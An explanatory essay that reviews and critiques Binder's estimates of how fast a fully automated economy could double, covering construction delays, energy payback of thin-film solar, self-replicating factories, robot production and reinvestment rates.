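Oil is also the resource most likely to run out. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into producing today's capital. Doubling that capital would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during the build-up. Increasing it fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

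An economy that kept doubling would therefore soon have to run mainly on electricity from other sources. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines do, and Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fossil fuel. On that assumption, electricity use rises by only 42%. But solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants require a lot of capital before they produce anything, so growth is slower than the 0.79 a year of an economy with unlimited fossil fuels:

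| Source of all electricity | Growth rate at 2023 costs | Growth rate at projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Wind, without storage | 0.57 | 0.65 |

At 2023 costs, the solar economy takes almost two years to double. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes four hours of batteries, which would not keep a factory running through the night. A grid that mixed several sources would need less storage, but it would need transmission lines and backup plants, which the calculation leaves out. Solar plants designed for fast construction instead of a long life might shorten the doubling time considerably.

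### Waiting for construction

A factory produces nothing until it is finished. This delay matters little at ordinary growth rates, but an economy growing at 0.8 a year becomes five times as large during a two-year construction project. The steel and concrete in the unfinished building could have been helping to make more capital elsewhere during those two years.

A simple model shows how much this slows growth. Suppose that an economy's capital K could grow at a rate r if new machines started work at once. If they start work only after a delay of τ years, then the machines that come into use today are the ones that the economy produced τ years ago, when it had less capital:

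yearly increase in capital now = r × K(τ years ago).

If the economy grows steadily at a rate g, its capital τ years ago was e^(−gτ) times what it is now. Dividing both sides by the present capital gives

g = r × e^(−gτ).

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster an economy grows, the smaller it was when it made the machines that are now coming into use. For any given r and τ, a few rounds of trial and error are enough to find g. With a delay of half a year, the results are:

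| Growth rate without delay (r) | Doubling time without delay | Growth rate with delay (g) | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 8 | 1 month | 2.4 | 3.5 months |

With a six-month delay before new machines start work, making capital ten times as productive, from r = 0.8 to r = 8, makes the economy grow only four times as fast. An economy that doubled every month would double six times before each new machine started work. This would require an r of about 530, which means producing the equivalent of the entire capital stock every 16 or 17 hours. Doubling times of weeks therefore depend at least as much on shortening delays as on improving machines.

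The relevant delay is the average time that each part of a factory sits unused before production starts, which is shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes a year to build, the foundations sit unused for about a year but the last machines go into use almost immediately, so the average delay is about six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is close to the best current practice. Most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months.

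His main estimate does not depend on that. It uses an average delay of six months for structures, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. If structures took two years to build, their average delay would be a year, and the growth rate would fall by about another 0.07.

One month for equipment looks optimistic. Standard machines arrive within weeks, but specialised ones can take more than a year. Counting Atoms (2026), an essay by the head of a machining-software company, reports that buyers of power transformers wait 128 to 144 weeks and that makers of gas turbines have orders stretching to 2029. Most of the wait for a transformer is time in a queue, since a large one takes only about three months to make. An economy with enough transformer factories would not have this queue.

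How much chips slow growth depends on their share of the economy's capital. In an economy growing at a rate g, a delay of τ years has the same effect as multiplying the cost of the delayed capital by e^(gτ). Suppose that money spent on a chip factory is tied up for three years on average, including the time needed to raise the yield. At a growth rate of 0.59, this is equivalent to making the factory almost six times as expensive. That would raise the cost of the whole capital stock by only about 5% if chips made up 1% of it, but would more than double the cost if they made up a quarter.

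### The combined effect

Binder adds the corrections one at a time. These are his growth rates per year before any consumption:

| | Plants run as now | Emergency production | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining and fossil fuel costs doubled | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

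Binder thinks the likely range lies between the last two columns, which means a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time of 14 to 9 months.

The upper figure is probably too high. Doubling the cost of mining and fossil fuels lowers growth much less in the last column than in the one before it, because the model assumes that mines and wells run for 46 hours a week, the length of a miner's working week, and so overstates their spare capacity. If mines and wells could produce no more than in the emergency case, the upper figure would be about 0.8, or a doubling in ten to eleven months.

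The table also understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. Binder intends the doubled mining costs to cover the switch to a renewable grid, but they lower the emergency rate only to 0.70. His own electrified economies grow at 0.45 to 0.50 before any construction delays. With the same delays, they would grow at about 0.40 to 0.44 and double every 19 to 21 months.

The correction for robots and computing is the least certain of the three. Engineers know construction times and ore grades to within a factor of two or three, but the amount of computing needed to replace a worker is uncertain by more than a factor of 100.

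## Methods chosen for speed, and the limit set by energy

All the growth rates above assume that an automated economy would make things the way American firms made them in 2017, with robots in place of the workers. Binder considers this conservative, because firms designed those methods around people and their wages. Later in his series he recalculates the maximum growth rate with methods chosen for speed, using only techniques that firms use or have used. He gets 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The slower end of that range has fairly good support, at least for an economy that burns fossil fuels. Doubling in weeks would take technology that nobody has yet built at scale, although Binder finds that energy supply need not prevent it.

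### How prices shape a factory

Labour is expensive in rich countries, so firms often buy machines that save a few workers even if the machines are costly to build. Cheap borrowing, at about 5% after inflation, also encourages firms to build the long-lived factories described earlier. Both choices increase the capital used per unit of output.

Full automation would make labor cheaper and borrowing more expensive. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. Interest rates would rise to roughly the growth rate of the economy, since nobody would lend at 5% if the same money could build machines that doubled in number every year.

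The interest on a $1 million building is $50,000 a year at a 5% rate and $700,000 a year at 70%. Making the building 10% cheaper would save $5,000 a year in interest at 5% and $70,000 at 70%, but the building would wear out faster. If today's design is already the best one at today's rate of 5%, the extra wear must cost about $5,000 a year, so the flimsier building is clearly the better choice at 70%.

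The same reasoning applies to machines. An economy that doubles every year becomes a billion times larger over the life of a machine that lasts thirty years. The machine's last twenty years are worth almost nothing to the people deciding whether to build it.

### Factories without people

Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling every 12 months. Binder assumes that robots produce around the clock, that construction is as fast as the fastest projects so far, and that permits cause no delays. The rate does not account for the declining quality of ores and oil wells. Correcting for this lowered the growth rate by about a tenth with 2017 methods, and Binder has not repeated the correction for the new methods.

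The simplest change is to stop building things that exist only for people. The fastest-growing mix of industries already leaves out most homes and shops, but a steel company still has offices, runs a payroll and buys meals for staff. Binder removed from every row of the tables what a company without staff would not need. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings. He also took 10% off the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings, because vehicles would no longer need cabs and the buildings would no longer need toilets or car parks. The growth rate rises to 0.88, a doubling time of nine and a half months.

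Binder is more confident about this step than any other, with good reason, because offices account for most of the effect and government statistics list them separately from warehouses and factories. The 10% is still a guess, as is the share of legal and accounting work that an automated company could do without.

Binder's next change is to run every plant like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Part of the gap reflects a good location or higher prices, which other plants cannot copy. Binder attributes about a third of the gap to management, research, computing and workers' education, all of which AI could provide everywhere. The effect on growth is small, because he assumes that half the improvement saves labour, which would already be cheap.

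Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could matter more. In Binder's upper estimate, this change alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to almost 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings. It is hard to know how much cheaper engineers could make things, since a foundation has to carry its load and a cable its current, however soon the owner plans to replace them. Binder had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate the possible saving for each type of capital, and no measurements support those estimates. He doubts that engineers could achieve all of these savings, though he thinks 10% for every type is probably conservative.

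With labour so cheap, companies would also use more of it and less machinery. The size of this shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, companies use inputs in fixed proportions whatever their prices. At 1, each input's share of total cost stays the same when its price changes, so companies buy far more of anything that becomes far cheaper.

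Binder takes his value from studies of manufacturing plants. At his central estimate, half of all industries use less than half as much ordinary machinery per unit of output, and more than twice as many robots and computers. But the studies measured how plants responded to small changes in wages, and he applies them to a fall of more than 90%. He warns against taking the results too seriously. Together, the four changes raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, depending on how much cheaper the equipment can become.

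### Borrowing methods from 1947

There is some historical evidence that an economy can manage with much less capital. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and Binder calculates from them that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Technology improved enormously over those seven decades, but much of the improvement in manufacturing consisted of replacing workers with more and better machines. Binder imagines a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. If labour costs almost nothing, the 1947 mill is the better investment.

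An automated economy could not rely on 1947 methods alone, because 1947 had no robots and hardly any computers. Binder therefore treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands. Each island uses its own year's production methods, with robots and computers from the 2017 island, and the islands trade goods that have changed little. A computer program finds the cheapest source of each good. The program cannot pick only the best parts of a year's methods, so a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 construction and 1972 law firms.

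Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough for the islands to trade. The comparison is most reliable for goods like electricity and aluminium, which Binder can measure in kilowatt-hours or tonnes. For most machinery, he has to compare inflation-adjusted sales in 1987 and 2017, which are a much weaker guide to what a machine can do. In the fastest-growing combination, heavy materials tend to come from the oldest islands and most machinery from the 1987 island.

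These are the growth rates before any consumption:

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with robots | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods, with nothing built for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Old recipes for the most comparable goods, with nothing built for people | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
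| Old recipes for all 97 goods, with nothing built for people, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The 1947 data probably make the old methods look faster than they were. American firms had invested little during the Depression, and the war held back civilian investment, so many of their machines were old. The national accounts count old machines as very little capital, even if they still work well. Binder also assumes that factories had as much spare capacity in 1947 as in 2017, although in 1947 they were supplying a post-war boom.

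Growth of about 1 a year is much better supported than growth of 2. Removing the offices and using old recipes for bulk materials gives a doubling time of seven or eight months without much guesswork. The economy would double in less than five months only if nearly all the uncertain savings were achieved. Binder suspects that poorer countries, which use more labour and less machinery, have methods that would allow even faster growth, but he could not find tables detailed enough to check.

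### Why energy becomes the slowest part

All the rates in the table assume an economy that burns oil, gas and coal. Replacing these fuels would undo most of the gain. With robots working round the clock, no offices and no construction delays, Binder's economy grows at 1.15 a year on fossil fuels and doubles in seven months. If it runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms, it grows at 0.48 a year and doubles in 17 months.

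Solar farms slow the economy's growth because they take a lot of energy to build. The energy payback time of a power plant is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If all the panels' electricity went into making more panels, their number would grow by a tenth each day and double in about seven days.

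In general, if the energy payback time is T, the growth rate cannot exceed

g = 1/T,

and the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693 × T. Any economy that depends on such panels faces the same limit, however productive its other industries are, because it cannot keep growing faster than its energy supply. Real growth would be slower, since the calculation gives the panel factories everything except energy for free and leaves no electricity for other uses.

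Binder applies the same idea to the input-output tables. The American electricity industry takes about a month to produce the electricity that goes into its own capital, including all the electricity its suppliers use. In an economy that runs entirely on solar power, that rises to 1.6 years. This limits the economy's growth rate to 0.64 a year, and the costs of everything else lower this limit to 0.48.

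### A power system that lasts one year

A better power system could come from making materials with less energy or from using less material. The first option is limited because chemistry sets a minimum energy, known as the Gibbs free energy, for turning what is in the ground and the air into a useful material. Turning iron ore into iron, for example, takes at least the energy needed to separate the iron from its oxygen. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. For some other materials, most of the energy goes into steps other than the chemical reaction. A copper mine has to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and crushing the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry does.

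Solar panels could be made with much less material. An ordinary silicon panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, mostly because it has to survive for decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder, with help from Claude, designed a complete power system on that basis.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer need only be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The rest is mostly plastic and thin coatings that keep out water and prevent scratches. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make, and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it takes 28 hours to generate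 as much energy as was used to make it.

Most of the energy cost comes from making the electricity available at night and far away. This is how the cost divides up in a system that includes batteries and sends its power 1,000 km:

| Part of the system | Energy to build (megajoules per watt delivered) | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
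| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material. The batteries let the transmission line carry a steady current day and night. Without them, the line would have to be thick enough for the midday peak, and the payback time would be about 12 days, even with no batteries to build.

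If making each material took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. No real industry could reach that minimum, and even reaching it would shorten the payback time only threefold. This confirms that Binder's design gets most of its speed from using so little material.

Several parts of the design are unproven. The best perovskite cells of this type have reached an efficiency of 28% in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25% for panels in the field. Manufacturers do not yet make these cells on a large scale. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have tested it only for hundreds of hours. This matters little, because the batteries would still return about half the energy with a simpler catalyst.

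The short lifetime would waste relatively little energy. Rebuilding the whole system every year would take about 3% of the energy it produced, not counting the energy needed to build the factories.

### Adding the factories and the delays

The payback time of 10.4 days counts the energy used to make the power system but not the energy used to build the factories that make it. This omission hardly matters at ordinary growth rates, because each factory produces for decades. It matters more in a fast-growing economy, where most factories are new and have not yet produced much.

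Smelters make the aluminium for the transmission lines in pots. A pot designed to last a year produces about 810 tonnes in that time. Making this aluminium takes 62 million megajoules, while building the pot takes 2.6 million. The pot therefore has to run for about 16 days to use as much energy as it took to build, a period Binder calls its breakeven time. If the economy doubled every 13 days, the average pot would be 19 days old, and building pots would add more than 80% to the energy needed to make aluminium.

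Binder makes the same estimate for all 36 processes involved. Multiplying each process's contribution to the payback time by its breakeven time, and adding up the results, gives 154 days squared. The full payback time is then

T = 10.4 + 154g,

where g is the growth rate per day. The second term grows with g because faster growth makes the average factory younger. Since g cannot exceed 1/T, the highest possible rate solves 154g² + 10.4g = 1. That gives about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

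Delays lengthen this to 16 days. A robot crew that finishes a solar field at sunset has to wait until morning for any power, and refining copper or nickel takes about a week. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and an aluminium smelter up to five, because workers have to heat its lining slowly to keep it from cracking. The shortest doubling times for Binder's four designs are:

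| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, without batteries | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, without batteries | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Cutting the payback time from 10.4 days to 1.7 shortens the doubling time by less than half, because the factories and delays remain. Transport between factories would add more time. Binder finds that even if every step of the supply chain delayed materials by twelve days, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

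Claude also estimated the size of each factory and how long it would take to build. For the same output, most of the factories are one to six times lighter than their present-day equivalents. The fleet of lorries is 19 times lighter because it runs all day and night.

Binder's best check on these estimates is to put the new power system into the 2017 input-output tables, so that today's kinds of factories build it. The doubling time, before delays, rises from 13 days to 32. Doubling the energy supply in a month or two therefore doesn't depend on the untested factory designs, though it still depends on the film.

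### How long energy could keep doubling

Growth at this speed would soon run out of room. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and supplying that would take at least 450,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Sweden. The film would cover all the land on Earth after another eight or nine doublings, which would take less than nine months at one doubling a month.

Some materials would run short earlier. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both used in the perovskite layers, would not last three doublings. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and the panels would need a recipe without caesium. By Binder's figures, the world's known copper resources would be enough for panels on only about 28% of the land. Copper would therefore probably become a problem sooner than he thinks, since he expects that only after panels cover most of the land.

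### Why the whole economy would be slower

A doubling time of ten days to a month applies to energy alone. A shortage of energy would not prevent such growth, but a shortage of robots, chips or machine tools still might. If energy were free, Binder's economy without offices would grow at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, and still take five and a half months to double. To double every month, the rest of its capital would have to become more than five times as productive, even without construction delays.

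Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, since the power system already needs large amounts of metal and the calculation includes the plants that make it. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing. Chips look the most difficult, because an advanced chip takes about 90 days to pass through the factory, and an economy that doubled every month would grow eightfold in that time. Even if AI cut this to 30 days, as Binder assumes in his estimate of construction and production delays, the economy would double while each chip was being made.

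A high return on a single robot is a good reason to expect investors to buy robots quickly, but it does not show how fast an economy can copy itself. The return depends on what people will pay for the robot's work, and the robot uses factories, roads and power stations that somebody else has already built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for much faster growth on the basis of such a return, because a robot that earned 200% a year would pay for itself in under six months, and the number of robots could then double in a matter of months. Binder's robots pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy they belong to takes about a year to double.

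### Lunar factories and miniature machine shops

Designs for self-copying factories run into the same difficulty. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one that Freitas designed for a 1980 NASA study. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, and its robots would melt lunar soil into a floor 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. The factory would extract useful elements from the soil, turn them into parts, and build more of itself from them. It would use 1.7 megawatts and copy itself in a year, so after ten years of doubling it would be about a thousand times as large.

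The designers assumed the one-year figure, so it does not independently support Binder's estimate. They chose it for much the same reasons as they chose the seed's mass, which they based partly on figures in earlier studies.

The design is more informative about how much a complete factory has to contain. Earlier studies had let the factory import at least 4–10% of its materials. The NASA team wanted it to make everything, including its own chips, which would come from a 7-ton plant. That may have seemed reasonable for the simple chips of 1980, but a single ASML EUV machine, used to make today's advanced chips, weighs more than the whole 100-ton seed.

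*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay by an engineer, takes the opposite approach and lets the factory import whatever is hard to make. It proposes an "Autofac", a shed one metre across that contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and about ten other tools. An AI in a distant data centre would control it. The engineer estimates that the Autofac could copy itself in five weeks.

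The estimate starts from a full-sized machine shop. A machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in it, which the engineer works out from their price and confirmed with a professional. He then makes everything five times smaller. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed but has only a fifth as far to go, each job takes a fifth of the time. Working without sleep or breaks makes the machine four times as fast again, but he allows twice the time because the robot would be clumsier than a person. The result is

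1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks.

*The Industrial Explosion* also argues that smaller things are faster to build, and gives the additional reason that a small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in more material per kilogram. The engineer suggests doing most of the copying at the smallest size and building larger machines only at the end.

Size matters for machining, an effect the input-output tables leave out completely. But much of an economy cannot shrink. A small furnace loses heat too quickly, so the engineer thinks a steel mill would have to melt at least a cubic metre of metal at a time, enough for about 100 Autofacs. Electric motors become larger relative to other parts as machines shrink. Chips would gain nothing, because their circuits are already as small as manufacturers can make them.

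The five-week figure also leaves out everything the Autofac receives from outside. For each copy, somebody has to supply about 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, plus 3 kilowatts of continuous power. The engineer hopes that Autofacs could eventually build their own windmills and steel mills. Each new Autofac would then need only a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics, wire, abrasives and other things it cannot make.

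He imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after three years. They would need a billion starter packs, nearly all of them in the last two years, so the industries that make the packs would have to double almost as fast as the Autofacs do. At 3 kilowatts each, the Autofacs would use 3 terawatts, nearly as much as the world's present electricity supply. The estimate is plausible for how fast machine tools could copy themselves if everything else were plentiful, but it doesn't cover how fast chip factories and power stations could grow.

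### Algae that double in hours

Living things copy themselves far faster than any of these machines. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, using sunlight for energy. An organism has to double its size before it can divide, and according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), how fast it grows depends on either how fast it can make new molecules or how fast it can take in energy. Small cells can do both quickly because they sit in the water that carries their nutrients and nothing inside them has far to travel.

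*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses fast-growing organisms to indicate how fast industry could grow at its peak. Factories would not face the predators, disease and scarce food that hold back living things. Engineers can also plan ahead, accepting slow growth for a while to build something that will grow faster later, which evolution cannot do.

The argument about planning is good, but the one about predators and food adds little. Algae double every few hours only when they already have plenty of nutrients and nothing is eating them, so removing predators and food shortages could not make them grow any faster.

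Binder replies that algae could not power an economy because they cannot generate electricity, form large solid structures or move energy over long distances. They do prove that a complex system can physically copy itself within hours. But a cell makes everything it needs in one tiny space, while an economy has to move ore, parts and power, sometimes over long distances. In Binder's solar design with batteries and 1,000 km of transmission, cables, converters and power lines take almost two-thirds of the energy. Even nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, would need similar cables and batteries to send power that far. Binder says that if it could do all its work where the sunlight fell, energy alone would not rule out a doubling time of several days.

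## From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The maximum growth rate requires a mix of industries that no economy has today. Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, there would be too few machine tools to equip the factories they would work in. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Growth would also depend on how much of the output people chose to consume and what governments allowed.

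### The time to the first doubling

A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that investors put a fixed share f of GDP each year into a separate sector where machines do all the work. The sector reinvests everything it produces, so its capital K grows at the maximum rate λ, on top of what the investors add:

yearly increase in K = λK + fY.

Here Y is the GDP of the existing economy, which the model treats as constant. If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

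K = (fY/λ) × (e^(λt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. That takes capital worth κY, where κ is the capital-output ratio. Setting K equal to κY and solving for t gives

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λκ/f).

With a maximum growth rate of 0.6 a year and a capital-output ratio of 3, the formula gives these times:

| Share of GDP invested in the automated sector | Time until total output doubles |
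|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 6.0 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years |

Binder gives about five years if 13% of GDP is invested and about twelve if 0.1% is. The share matters little because the sector soon supplies most of its own capital. Investing a tenth as much adds just under four years, the time the sector takes to grow tenfold by itself. The growth rate, λ, matters more. If it were 0.3, the economy would take 6.9 years to double even with 13% of GDP invested.

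Investing 13% would use all of today's private investment in physical capital, even the part that replaces worn-out machines and buildings, so the old economy would shrink. A share of 5% seems more realistic. But a capital-to-output ratio of 3 is too high for a sector that grows at 0.6 a year, because it must produce at least 60% of the value of its capital annually. Its ratio must therefore be below 1.7, which would cut the time at 13% to about three and a half years. The higher ratio makes sense only if the new sector has to match the old one's whole range of products, including houses.

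### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

The simple model assumes that money can always buy the right machines. Binder's larger model drops that assumption by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. (With all 398, a computer would take too long to find the best path.) An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capacity it builds. No industry can produce more than its capital allows. The planner can build new capital only from the goods left over after industries have supplied each other, replaced worn-out equipment and provided households with everything they consume today.

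The planner must choose a goal, but the choice hardly affects the plan. This follows from the turnpike theorem, which Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described in 1958. The quickest way to make a long car journey is usually to drive to the motorway (a turnpike, in American English), stay on it most of the way, and leave it near the destination. For an economy, the motorway is the fastest-growing mix of industries. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years would spend most of that time building steelworks and machine factories, and would turn to shoes only near the end.

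Binder tracks electricity and other utilities because every industry needs energy, and because they are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. Without construction delays, they reach these milestones:

| Plant use and labour costs | 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now, with free labour | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| As now, paying for robots and computing | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
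| Round the clock, paying for robots and computing | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metals double within months, because they are such a small part of today's economy that the planner can quickly redirect steel, power and building crews to them. Utilities take longer to double because they are already large, which leaves less to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. By the third doubling, the economy has almost reached the fastest-growing mix. In the round-the-clock case, that doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the 71-industry model's minimum of one year.

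Construction delays and consumption both lengthen the first doubling. These are Binder's results for round-the-clock production:

| Largest share of GDP that the economy invests | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With half of GDP invested and an average delay of half a year, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70% of GDP doesn't speed up growth further, because the machine industries cannot physically expand any faster.

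The headline figure of four years therefore assumes that plants run day and night. If they ran as they do now, electricity would take more than four years to double, even if every power station were completed the day its materials arrived.

Demolishing what the economy no longer needs would barely speed up growth. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in homes, shops and hospitals. Binder let the planner take these apart and reuse the materials. Even assuming no materials were lost, the first doubling came only a few months sooner, because people are using most of those buildings and a house contains little that a machine factory needs.

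The planner's large advantage over real investors is knowing exactly what to build and in what order. Binder expects real investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might rise during the boom. Binder's model also starts with robots that already work well, which makes the transition too fast. But by the time AI can do all work, the economy may already have moved a long way towards making chips, power stations and machines, which would shorten the transition.

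### Whether anyone could build the robots in time

In Binder's model, the number of robots in the United States passes 20 million after about four years of round-the-clock production and reaches hundreds of millions after eight. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), provides a check on those numbers. They start from existing factories and parts and ask what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became almost unlimited.

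Factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms are a more mature product, with about 570,000 made in 2025 and output doubling every eight years.

Wars show how much faster production can grow when money stops being a constraint. American output of fighter planes grew 25% a year before the Second World War and 180% a year during it. Synthetic rubber went from almost nothing to a full industry in four years. In the cases most like robotics, the factor by which output multiplied each year rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. Binder cites a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot, which comes from applying this wartime speed-up to their present growth.

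The first delay is building new factories, which takes six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Labour is a minor problem by comparison. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

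If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible. (Binder quotes their range as 5 to 15 million, but they think the supply of reducers might allow 15 million and that exceeding it would take unusual luck.) If production climbed steadily to 5 to 10 million a year, the world would have built roughly 4 to 8 million humanoids after three years, and 13 to 28 million after four if growth continued at the same pace.

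Binder's 20 million is within that range, but his robots are all in the United States, while the study counts production worldwide. However, the study leaves out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves, and many of Binder's robots would not need to be humanoids. His numbers look achievable, though perhaps a year or two later than in his model.

Hundreds of millions of robots would strain the supply of raw materials for motors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* estimates that ten million robots a year would need about 12% of the existing supply of heavy rare earths, metals that help magnets withstand heat. At that rate, 100 million a year would need about 120% of the existing supply. Manufacturers would have to open many new mines or design motors that do without these metals.

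### How much to reinvest

When Binder's planner holds consumption at today's level, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, far above its share today. People would presumably consume more as the economy grew eightfold, so the actual growth rate would be lower than this maximum.

If the economy reinvests a share s of its net output, it grows at a rate of about sλ, so Binder's doubling time of 20 months with half reinvested implies a maximum rate λ of about 0.83 a year. His rate for round-the-clock production, after all corrections, is 0.59 a year, which would give a doubling time of about 28 months with half reinvested. The true doubling time would be slightly shorter, because construction delays reduce growth less in an economy that grows more slowly. Consumption would double as often as output.

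Economists often estimate how much a society would save with a rule that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey. It assumes a planner who wants to maximise people's wellbeing over time. Along the best path, consuming one more dollar today must be worth as much as investing it and consuming the proceeds later. Two things make later consumption worth less. People will be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, and they may also care less about the future or doubt that they will live to see it. If consumption grows at a rate g, the first effect reduces the value of an extra dollar by ηg a year, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The second reduces it by ρ a year. The return on investment, λ, has to make up for both, so λ = ρ + ηg, and therefore

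g = (λ − ρ)/η.

At η = 1, someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. At η = 2, they get a quarter as much. With λ = 0.59, ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, growth is (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or 0.33 a year. The economy then doubles every 2.1 years and reinvests about 55% of its net output. The example in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives almost the same growth rate with round-the-clock production, 0.32 a year, and a rate of 0.57 if machines never stop.

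Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. But these estimates come from economies where investments return a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how people would behave if investments returned 60%. If η were 4, the same calculation would give growth of only 0.12 a year. Growth would also be slower if people feared war or confiscation enough to raise ρ to 0.30. With η at 1.5, it would fall to 0.19, and the economy would take more than three and a half years to double.

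Real economies have no planner, so the reinvestment share depends on who receives the income. Workers' savings fund part of today's investment, and automation that lowers wages also lowers those savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of machines and AI covers all the investment that further automation needs, without workers' savings. Until then, rapid automation can undermine its own funding. Automation can bring breakaway closer even when it reduces total output, if it shifts enough income to owners who save more of it. The model does not estimate when a real economy would reach breakaway.

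Investors might also stop investing too early, which the planner in Binder's model could never do. In a model by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, an economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot, and it stays at the lower level if investors price AI sensibly. It reaches the higher level only if they overvalue AI for long enough to build the capital. If they notice their mistake too soon, the transition fails, even though the technology works.

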